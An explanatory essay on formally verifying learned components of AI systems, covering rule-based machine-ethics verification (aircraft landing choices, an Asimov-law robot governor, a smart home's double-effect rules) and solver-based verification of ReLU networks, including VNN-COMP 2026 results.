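# Verifying learned components of AI systems: symbolic representations and learned ethical preferences

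## Why learned components are hard to verify

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and engineers have applied it to communication protocols, wheel brakes and air traffic control. It was developed for programs, circuits and logical models, whose parts have definite meanings that a proof can refer to. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody assigns a meaning to any single weight, so a proof about the network has few parts with definite meanings to refer to.

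*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) considers what this means for machines that make ethical decisions. The position paper came out of *Engineering Moral Agents*, a week-long seminar for philosophers and engineers held in 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's report, also titled *Engineering Moral Agents* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2016), lists how to formalise, validate, verify and modify a machine's "ethics" among the seminar's questions.

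Sub-symbolic learning stores its result in numerical parameters that have no stated meaning individually. Charisi and colleagues claim that the usual kind of formal verification needs a symbolic representation of what such a system has learned, such as rules, formulas or programs, whose parts have a stated meaning. They also expect both proof and testing to reach their limits on learning procedures, "especially where new ethical principles and preferences of behavior are learned". Both claims appear in a single bullet point as expert judgement, with no theorem or experiment to support them.

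### What a proof needs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The two models together make up the formal description. The property is the specification, a precise statement of the requirement the system must meet.

A thermostat controller might have three rules. It switches the heater on if the room is below 18 degrees, switches it off if the room is above 22, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The specification could be that a room that starts at 20 degrees always stays between 17 and 23. A proof also needs a description of the room. In this example, the controller reads the temperature once a minute, and between readings the room warms by one degree with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off.

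Model checking examines every possible execution of such a model. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, it warms to 23, the heater goes off, the room cools to 17, and the heater comes on again. The run repeats after only twelve distinct combinations of temperature and heater setting, and a run that starts with the heater off joins the same cycle. None of the twelve combinations violates the specification, so the specification holds. If a programmer had typed 24 instead of 22 in the second rule, the model checker would have returned a counterexample in which the temperature rises from 20 to 24, one degree at a time, and goes outside the limits at 24.

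Deductive proof derives the requirement from a logical description of the system, without checking its states one by one. The room could rise above 23 degrees only by warming from a reading above 22, and above 22 the second rule keeps the heater off. It could fall below 17 only by cooling from a reading below 18, where the first rule keeps the heater on. This argument covers temperatures with any number of decimal places, which no state-by-state search could list. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) write the deductive approach as ⊢ ψ_S ⇒ φ, meaning that the property φ follows from the formula ψ_S that describes the system. They write model checking as M ⊨ φ, meaning that φ holds in the model M.

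According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), model checking runs automatically and produces counterexamples that help with debugging, but users easily build models too large to analyse. Theorem proving, the computer-assisted form of deductive proof, has handled very large problems, including the four-colour theorem. However, it requires expert users and doesn't automatically give them a counterexample when a proof fails.

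Neither method can correct a bad input. A real room may reach 30 degrees on a summer afternoon with the heater off. The thermostat proof remains valid, but it assumes the room never warms up by itself.

The specification can also be wrong, and validation checks for this. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal distinction between verification, which checks whether developers are building the product right, and validation, which checks whether they are building the right product.

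Dennis and Fisher programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which, among other conditions, a bad consequence may never be the means to a good one. The home could switch on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Burning lights had a value of −1, for the resources they consume, and people's safety had a value of +10. In a fire at night, the home was supposed to turn on the lights and get everybody out, but it did not attempt the evacuation. People needed light to find their way out, and because the light had a negative value, the principle ruled out using it as a means to safety. The software had applied the principle correctly, but Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen this result. They suspect that many people asked to sign off on the same rules would have missed it too.

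### When a network replaces the rules

Suppose a small neural network replaces the three rules. It takes the temperature and the current heater setting as inputs, and outputs on or off. Its makers train it on a log of ten thousand occasions when the residents worked the switch by hand. With one layer of twenty units between input and output, the network consists of 81 numbers: 60 weights and 21 offsets.

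An engineer can find the number 22 in the rule-based controller, explain what it does, and change it. None of the network's 81 numbers is a switching temperature. If the network switches near 22 degrees, it does so because of all 81 together. Luckcuck describes the general contrast between symbolic and sub-symbolic AI. Symbolic systems use explicit statements and rules, which makes them easier to inspect, but somebody has to supply the knowledge, and some problems are hard to put into rules. Sub-symbolic systems, such as neural networks, suit tasks where people cannot easily say how to reach the right decision, but their decisions are harder to inspect and verify.

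The network also lacks a written specification, because its makers trained it on ten thousand examples instead of writing down what it should do. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) similarly contrasts formal methods, which require an exact specification, with ordinary data-driven practice, which relies on samples. For a thermostat, the missing specification is easy to supply, since the range from 17 to 23 degrees can serve as a requirement for the network just as it did for the rules. It is much harder to supply for a component that recognises pedestrians in camera images. A full specification would have to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a human being, and an engineer who had that definition would have little need to train a network. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls specifying such perception components "extremely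 difficult, if not impossible".

Size also makes learned components hard to verify. Exact methods can handle a network of 81 numbers. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, can search for any temperature above 23 at which the heater would be on. Seshia and colleagues already regarded thousands of parameters and non-linear parts as a challenge. Language models are many orders of magnitude larger, and Drechsler and Plump (2026) judge in *Formal Raising* that verifying the models' arbitrary internals is unrealistic with current techniques.

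The 2017 claim needs a careful reading, because a solver can work on the small network. The weights define an exact mathematical function, so a trained network has a formal description, but not one whose parts mean something to a person. Whether this matters depends on the property being verified. "The heater is off above 23 degrees" involves only the network's input and output, while "the system puts a resident's safety before the electricity bill" involves things that appear nowhere among the weights.

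Verification is also harder if training never stops. Suppose the thermostat keeps adjusting to the residents' corrections. Each correction changes some of the network's 81 numbers, so a proof completed before the correction may not hold afterward. Seshia and colleagues say that verification must then either account for future changes in the learner or proceed incrementally while the system runs.

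### What "verifying learning" can mean

Verifying the learning in this thermostat could mean quite different things. The most direct is to prove that the trained network, with its 81 numbers frozen, never leaves the heater on at temperatures above 23. The proof covers only that network and must be redone after each update.

A proof about the training procedure would cover every network it can produce. For example, it might show that training always produces a network that keeps the heater off above 23 degrees. Statistical learning theory guarantees only that a network which does well on enough sample readings will very probably do well on further readings from the same source. Seshia and colleagues want specifications to guide training from the start, so that learned components satisfy the desired properties by construction.

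Engineers can also leave the network alone and prove something about the system around it. They could fit a cut-off that disconnects the heater above 23 degrees whatever the network's output, and the proof would then be about the cut-off. Seshia and colleagues recommend this approach when a learned component has no specification of its own. Their example is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from every object, a requirement that can be stated without referring to any learned part. Luckcuck similarly advises engineers to use sub-symbolic parts only for the functions that suit them, and to design the architecture so that failures in those parts do not spread.

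However, a cut-off needs a condition that it can measure, such as a temperature of 23 degrees. No instrument measures harm, so a guard against harmful actions would need a component that recognises them, and that component would probably have to be learned too. Guarding the system therefore works best for physical limits and much less well for ethical ones.

Charisi and colleagues do not separate these meanings. They demand a symbolic representation of the learned content, which is the trained result, but their warning about ethical preferences concerns "learning procedures". Progress on one may not bring progress on the other.

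### Machines that learn ethics

Researchers in machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computational systems, sort their methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) credits this division to Allen, Smit and Wallach. In a top-down approach, programmers turn an ethical theory or a set of principles into rules that the machine applies. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns ethical behaviour from data or experience. The model Delphi, for example, learned from 1.7 million annotations of moral judgements, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). A hybrid approach combines the two, for instance by learning how good or bad outcomes are and feeding these values into a theory that programmers have written down.

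Dennis and Fisher, who helped write the 2017 paper, restate its claim in terms of top-down and bottom-up systems. Top-down systems are generally easier to verify because researchers can draw on long experience of verifying programs, and they have already proved properties of several rule-based ethical agents. The same techniques apply to a hybrid system that learns an explicit set of rules. Purely bottom-up systems have all the difficulties of machine learning, and it may not yet be possible to verify them formally.

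So the obstacle is the form in which a system stores what it has learned. Charisi and colleagues mention a program by Anderson and Anderson that derived a readable ethical rule from example dilemmas. A verifier can check such a rule directly, although someone still has to decide what requirements it should satisfy.

Testing requires the same decision, because a tester has to know which answer is right, and people disagree about many dilemmas. Charisi and colleagues discuss one proposal, the ethical Turing test, in which a machine and an ethicist are given the same dilemmas and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. The result depends on which ethicist and dilemmas are chosen, and it gives no assurance about preferences the machine acquires after the test. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues nevertheless advise certifiers to fall back on such scenarios when a system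 has no explicit ethical reasoning to verify.

The 2017 claim raises three questions. The first is whether a symbolic representation is necessary, since solvers can already prove some properties from the weights alone. The second is whether one can be obtained. In *Moral Preferences*, a set of slides on ethics in machine decisions, Rossi asks whether it is possible to generate decision trees that are faithful to a machine learning system's behaviour. A tree that is only roughly faithful may be wrong in exactly the case that matters. The third is whether a symbolic representation is enough. Drechsler and Plump built a small program that ranks actions by explicit ethical properties, such as whether an action violates someone's autonomy, but it takes those properties as given. If another component has mistaken manipulation for honest advice, the ranking will be formally correct, but the chosen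 action may still be wrong.

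## What can be proved when the ethics are written as rules

When programmers write a machine's ethics as rules, the machine already has the kind of symbolic representation that the 2017 paper calls for. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have verified several such machines, including an uncrewed aircraft and a small humanoid robot. Anyone who wants to verify learned ethical preferences the same way would first have to turn them into something like these rules.

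### Principles, ranks and plans

The rules take the form of an ethical policy, a set of ethical principles ranked by how bad it is to violate them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built such a policy into a program that chooses between plans. In Dennis and Fisher's notation, Eφ means that the program treats causing or allowing φ to be false as unethical. If φ stands for "nobody is hurt", Eφ forbids both hurting people and standing by while they get hurt. A policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of such principles and ≥ is the ranking, which must compare every pair of principles but allows ties.

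The policy for the aircraft has four general principles, from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft itself and do not damage property. A program cannot apply such general principles directly, because the effect of an action depends on the situation. Moving ten metres to the left, for example, may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore list concrete outcomes for each phase of a flight, such as "do not collide with airport hardware" for lining up on the runway, and give each one a number for how serious it is.

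To compare two plans, the program checks which principles each would violate. As Dennis explains in the slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, it leaves out the violations that both plans share and compares the worst of those that remain. The plan with the graver violation loses. If the worst remaining violations are equally grave, the plan with more violations loses.

One serious violation therefore outweighs any number of lesser ones. The program also ignores the degree of a violation, so a field with one person in it counts the same as a field with fifty. The aircraft may violate any of the principles when every other plan is worse, so none of them is an absolute prohibition.

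### An aircraft low on fuel

The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations pilots must obey, and the program assumes that these plans are ethical. The program consults the ethical policy only when it has no plan left or a plan has failed. A separate planner then offers new plans and lists the principles each would violate.

In one scenario, the aircraft runs low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites. The numbers in this table show how serious each violation is, with 5 as the worst.

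| Violation | Field with power lines | Field with people | Empty public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding with people (5) | no | yes | no |
| Damaging critical infrastructure (4) | yes | no | yes |
| Colliding with objects on the ground (3) | yes | no | no |
| Flying below 500 feet (2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Damaging the aircraft (1) | yes | no | no |

The field with people loses to both other sites because it has the only violation of gravity 5. The road and the field with power lines share two violations, damage to infrastructure and low flying. Without these, the road has no violations and the field with power lines has two, so the aircraft lands on the road.

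Dennis and Fisher describe a simpler version of the scenario, in which the aircraft may also be able to land in an empty field without violating any ethical principle. They used a model checker to examine the aircraft's choice for any combination of the four sites, fifteen of which have at least one site available. They confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was not available, and that its other choices matched what they wanted. In this version, however, landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines each violate only the principle against damaging property, so the policy gives no reason to prefer the road.

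The two rankings in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* also conflict. Damaging the aircraft is worse than damaging property in the general policy, but it is the least serious violation in the landing scenario, well below damaging infrastructure. A proof that the program always picks the plan with the least serious violations would succeed with either ranking, so it could not show which one was intended.

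In a second scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head on, and turning right, as the Rules of the Air prescribe, does not evade it. Three plans remain. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft. An emergency landing carries the same risk, breaks the 500-foot rule, and may hit objects on the ground. Dennis and colleagues let each plan either succeed or fail, and the model checker explored every order in which the aircraft might try them. The model had only 54 states, and each property took less than half a minute to verify.

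Dennis and colleagues proved four properties of the same form: whenever the current plan violates a given principle, every plan not yet tried violates that principle or one at least as serious. A program can satisfy all four without following the policy's ranking of plans. The emergency landing and the return to base both risk a collision with an aircraft, the gravest violation in this scenario, so a program that tried the emergency landing first would still satisfy the properties, although the policy ranks the return to base higher. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the aircraft always makes the most ethical choice.

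Dennis also describes a more general check, which leaves the plans unspecified and tries all combinations of violated principles. The proof then covers plans that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they violate only principles on the list.

### A robot that obeys Asimov's laws

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified a program that runs on a real robot. They used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test set of ethical rules. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the first two.

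The program is a governor, a separate layer that decides which of the available tasks the robot should carry out. It simulates each task and measures three things: how close the human would come to danger, how close the robot would get to the place it was ordered to go, and how close the robot itself would come to danger. It compares tasks first on the human's safety, and breaks ties by obedience, then by the robot's safety, and finally by walking distance or waiting time.

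Bremner and colleagues tried the governor with two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with one robot playing the human. When the robot playing the human walked towards a dangerous object, the governed robot moved to intercept it, even though this brought the governed robot too close to danger. When the robot playing the human stood still and ordered the governed robot to go to the dangerous object, it obeyed. The model checker was meant to cover all situations, while trials like these cover only a handful.

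Distances can take infinitely many values, so Bremner and colleagues left them out of the model and listed the possible results of comparing them. On each of the three measurements, the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equally good, which gives 27 combinations for two tasks. The model checker also varied whether the human was close to danger and the results of the tie-breakers. The model had 1,192 states, and each proof took less than a minute.

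The proofs established one property for each law:

- If the governor selects a task that puts the human in significant danger, the other task would put the human in greater danger.
- If it selects the task that leaves the robot further from its ordered destination, the other task would put the human in more danger.
- If it selects the task that puts the robot in more danger, the other task would either put the human in more danger or leave the robot further from its destination.

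Three tasks were much harder to check. They form three pairs to compare, which gives 27 × 27 × 27 = 19,683 combinations for the three measurements alone. Bremner and colleagues stopped the model checker after a week without a result.

Bremner and colleagues also tried to prove that the governor always eventually selects a task. The other three properties only restrict the tasks it selects, so a governor that never selected anything would satisfy them all. The proof failed quickly because some of the listed combinations were circular, with the first task better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. The governor then found no best task and selected none. No three real distances can produce such a circle, so they added an assumption that the comparisons were consistent and argued for it informally. With this assumption, they proved all four properties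 for three tasks. The model for the three laws had 1,708,076 states, and each proof took about three days.

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the governor generates three points for intercepting a human heading for danger. In the trials, however, it also compared the two objects in the arena, making five tasks. The governor uses the same rule for any number of tasks, so the properties probably hold for five as well, but the model checker did not show this.

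The proofs also apply to a model that software built automatically from the governor's Python code. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a model checker that works directly on Python. The team's experience with an earlier robot supports this caution. They had rebuilt its program by hand as a model and verified it on a grid of 25 squares, but the probabilities they calculated differed greatly from those in experiments.

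This work does not validate the laws themselves. Dennis and Fisher state that the check did not establish whether the chosen preferences matched the values of the people concerned. Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws because they are simple and well known, and acknowledge that the laws do not determine what a robot should do when two people are in danger and it can save only one.

The governor's 1.5-metre threshold is also an ethical decision, because it sets the distance from danger beyond which a person's safety stops affecting the choice of task. If two tasks both keep the human at least that far away, the governor treats them as equally safe and chooses between them based on obedience. The model contains no distances, so the proofs would be the same if the threshold were 0.15 metres.

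### Correct reasoning and correct rules

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties they have proved about ethical systems into two classes, which they compare to verification and validation. Proving properties of the first class shows that a program implements its ethical theory correctly, usually by showing that it always picks the least bad option according to that theory. The proofs about Asimov's laws belong here. Proving properties of the second class shows that the developers chose the right rules. The developers describe a scenario, decide what the system ought to do in it, and check that the system does it, as with the aircraft's choice of landing site.

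Like any test, a scenario property needs an agreed right answer. Most people would agree that an aircraft should prefer an empty field to a crowded one, but they disagree about trolley problems, where diverting a runaway trolley saves five people and kills one. Dennis suggests some less controversial checks, such as whether the system respects legal constraints and overriding safety concerns.

The smart home that would not evacuate shows why both classes are necessary. Its rules describe how each consequence comes about:

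- Switching on the lights makes them burn.
- People can see if the lights are burning or if it is day.
- People leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

If there is a fire at night and the home both switches on the lights (−1) and gets people to safety (+10), the total is +9. A program that only added up values would do both.

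The principle of double effect also requires a positive total, and it adds four conditions. The action must not be negative, none of its intended consequences may be negative, at least one intended consequence must be positive, and no negative consequence may cause a positive one. The program tests whether one consequence causes another by removing the first and working out what would change. If the lights were not burning, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. The burning lights are therefore a negative consequence that causes a positive one, and the principle forbids the plan. The home could still attempt the evacuation in the dark, but nobody would get out, and the total would not be positive.

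The implementation would pass a check here, but checking a scenario property can reveal the problem. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the home always chose to evacuate in a fire, day or night. Checking only daytime fires would have missed the problem with the lights, since people can see without them during the day.

The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print has other faults, which they do not discuss. It lists burning lights as an intended consequence of switching them on, although the principle does not allow intended consequences to be negative. The only other intended consequence is that people leave the house, and the model gives this no value. If a missing value counts as zero, no intended consequence is positive, and the principle forbids evacuation even by day. In Dennis's slides, people leaving the house has a value of −1. People become safe by leaving, so the condition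 on causes would again forbid evacuation at any hour.

The people who built the system could not agree on how to repair it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have no negative value, and the electricity would not be what gets people out, so the conflict with the condition on causes would disappear. This changes only the description, not the fire, the lights or the electricity bill. Whether the principle permits the rescue therefore depends on whether a programmer assigns the negative value to the lights or to the electricity.

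Some designers hope that if the people affected can read and approve a system's rules and values, no further verification will be needed. Dennis and Fisher argue against this using the smart home example, where each line of the model looks reasonable and the mistake appears only when someone works out what the lines imply together. A ranking extracted from a neural network would need the same scrutiny, however readable it was.

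### Rules that apply all the time

The aircraft and the robot apply ethics when they choose between plans or tasks. In *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017) argue that this approach, used in an earlier system by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, cannot handle rules about an agent's behaviour in general. They express moral rules as conditions that must hold in every state of the system. For example, one rule limits a self-driving car to 30 km/h in icy weather.

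Such rules can conflict. Another of their rules requires a car on a motorway to go at least 80 km/h, out of respect for other drivers, and on an icy motorway the car cannot obey both. A ranking of values resolves the conflict. If prudence ranks above respect, the minimum speed does not apply when there is ice. If the car is on its way to an emergency department, the ranking might be reversed. Bonnet and colleagues derive a consistent set of properties to prove from the rules and the ranking. Like Dennis and Fisher, they take the ranking as given.

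They use theorem proving to avoid the size limits of model checking, but a failed proof is hard to interpret. The car may break the rule, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists, and no automatic method can always tell which. A model checker that completes its search leaves no such doubt. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, still use model checking, on a model that sorts an autonomous system's actions into obligatory, permitted and forbidden ones.

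### What the proofs take as given

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to prove that a robot would always save people from falling into a hole. They modelled a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, a robot, and two people who might walk towards the hole. The proof failed because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and a person, and the robot could not reach the person in time.

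They then proved the more modest result that if the robot's program has recorded that a person is in danger and that there is a safe path to that person, it will never record that the person has fallen in. Both the condition and the conclusion refer only to these records, which researchers call the program's "beliefs". The 2016 result about the aircraft has the same limit, since it shows that the program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a machine in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, and aim instead to prove that it acts for the right reasons.

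Those reasons come from other parts of the system. The aircraft's program does not determine whether landing in a certain field would endanger people. It relies on a label from the planner, and in the prototype, programmers wrote the plans and their labels by hand for each scenario. The robot's governor relies on a simulation, which assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards some object. The simulation has no information about which objects are dangerous. If the planner labels an occupied field as empty, the aircraft will land there, and every proof about its program will remain valid. Dennis lists how to get the necessary information about a situation among the open research questions. For learned preferences, this becomes the problem of grounding, which means linking a symbol such as "harm" to the situations it applies to.

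The proofs also rely on a complete ranking, and even handwritten policies can fail to provide one. In their aircraft work, Dennis, Fisher and their co-authors consider what happens when two contexts overlap. Suppose one context ranks violation B as worse than violation A, and the other ranks violation C as worse than A. Neither compares B with C. If one plan involves B and another involves C, the program cannot determine which plan is more ethical. Preferences learned from examples could easily have gaps like this, since people may never have given an example that compares B with C.

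When a system learns how its users rank ethical principles and stores those rankings symbolically, Dennis and Fisher suggest checking it against standard scenarios and repeating the checks as the rankings change. But the system would first need named principles, a way to rank them, and reliable labels for its actions, none of which a trained network provides by itself.

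## Verifying a neural network directly from its weights

Although a trained network has no named principles, a solver can reason about the function its weights define without first extracting rules from it. For requirements about a network's inputs and outputs, the 2017 claim that verification needs a symbolic representation is therefore too strong.

### A network as a formula

Verifiers deal most often with networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds the results and an offset to get a sum z. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z; otherwise, it is off and outputs 0. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

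Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, show how to write such a network in logic. Each unit gets a variable Y for its weighted sum and a variable X for its output. Leaving out the offset, the constraint for a unit with k inputs is:

Y = w₁X₁ + … + w_kX_k, and (Y ≤ 0 → X = 0), and (Y > 0 → X = Y)

Together, the constraints for all the units hold for exactly the values the network computes. The formula therefore describes the network exactly, whereas an extracted rule set may only approximate it.

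Verifying a neural network means checking whether its output satisfies a constraint for every input in a given region. A solver does this by searching for a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output violates the constraint. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) writes the search as ∃x. x ∈ P ∧ f(x) ∈ Q, where f is the network, P is the region of inputs and Q is the set of forbidden outputs. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the constraint holds for every input in the region, including infinitely many that no one has tested.

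### A small proof

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of possible values through the network. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Adding the two intervals puts y between 0 and 2, which is true but too weak to prove the requirement. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as independent and so includes the case where both output 1. That case is impossible, since it would require x₁ to be greater than x₂ and x₂ to be greater than x₁.

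Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the exact answer. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is off and y = x₁ − x₂. Since x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 0, y is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. These two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds. If the requirement were y ≤ 0.9, the solver would find a counterexample in the first case, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

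### Why larger networks are hard

Once a solver has fixed which units are on, the network is a linear function, which solvers handle quickly. The difficulty is the number of cases, since n units that can each be on or off give up to 2ⁿ combinations. The small network has four, although its two units are never on together and are both off only when x₁ = x₂. A network with 300 units has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

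Solvers can skip many of these combinations, but probably not always enough to finish quickly. Elboher and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even in simple cases. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can always find a counterexample, or rule one out, quickly. Such a method could also quickly solve thousands of other problems that are considered hard.

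A set of test problems by Edoardo Manino encodes logical puzzles as networks with one hidden layer. Solving a puzzle means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a long list, where a typical clause is "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 when all three are false and 0 otherwise, so a layer of such units can detect failed clauses. Further units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A quick way to verify every network of this kind would therefore also be a quick way to solve every such puzzle.

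Many practical problems are easier than the worst case, because bounds on a unit's input can determine whether it is on or off before the solver splits the problem into cases. If x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5, then x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so the first unit is always on, the second is always off, and only one case remains. A smaller region of inputs leaves fewer units undecided, so the size of the region can matter more than the size of the network. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove.

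### Two families of tools

Constraint solvers work on the formula directly. Reluplex, published by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, extended a standard procedure for linear inequalities to handle ReLU units. Its successor, Marabou, combines logical search with linear programming, a method for deciding whether a set of linear inequalities can all hold. When Marabou cannot find an answer for the whole network at once, it solves separately for the cases where a unit is on and where it is off.

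Bound propagation starts from quickly computed estimates like the intervals above and improves them. The best-known tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the small network, where x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and the second's is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement without splitting.

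Straight lines can also be too loose. When x₁ = x₂, these two lines allow each unit an output of 1/2, although both units output 0. If the bounds do not settle the question, the tool splits the problem, computes tighter bounds for each part, and continues until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. The α in its name refers to adjusting the lines to get the tightest bounds, and the β to including each split's conditions in the calculation. Graphics processors do this work quickly. Other tools, such as NNV and PyRAT, propagate geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce.

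Reluplex became known for its results on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers, with five inputs that describe the situation, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The requirements restrict the advice for certain ranges of the inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, recall that the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 problems in this set within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 requirements and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

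### What the tools could verify in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition whose organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams competed on 16 sets of problems in the 2025 main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 main track had thirteen tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in all.

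The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems (94%), proving 1,982 requirements and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It solved all 1,080 problems from one set of very small sentence classifiers and 91% of the rest. Many of the problems were easy. A deliberately simple program, which searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without any splitting, solved 46% of all the problems.

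The table shows the winner's results on some of the sets.

| Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classification, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
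| Image classification, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classification, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool solved every problem about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, so size alone does not explain these results. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply and normalise values, and these operations are harder to bound than ReLU units. The designers of this set had already reduced the transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Whether proofs of this kind can ever cover the largest language models is disputed.

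Most of the image problems concern robustness. The tool checks whether a photograph that the network classifies correctly keeps the same classification when every pixel may change slightly. For the small transformers, the permitted change is 1/255 of the full brightness range. Each proof covers one photograph and its slightly altered versions. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for a network trained to be robust to changes of 2/255. The network classified 84% of the images correctly, but he obtained proofs for only 66%.

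A verifier can also fail to find a proof because the network does not meet the requirement, which can depend on how the network was trained. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with a penalty for violating a logical requirement, then checked them with Marabou. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, robustness held for 0% of the test cases without the penalty. With their version of the penalty, it held for 46% on average, though this varied widely between runs. The best rival method reached about 10%. On the harder Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, their average was 23%.

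### Can the verifier be trusted?

Verifiers can themselves have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, fourth-ranked NeuralSAT had 94, and an early version of a tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in its output.

The organisers usually did not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagreed, the organisers checked the proposed counterexample by running the network on it. They could therefore detect a false claim that a requirement holds only if another tool found a valid counterexample. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The designers of this set warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed most cases in which an attack could find a counterexample. Other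 sets address this weakness. The logical puzzles have known answers, and another set, on which the winner gave its one wrong answer, contains counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Few people would rely on such a program to certify an aircraft without knowing more about how it works.

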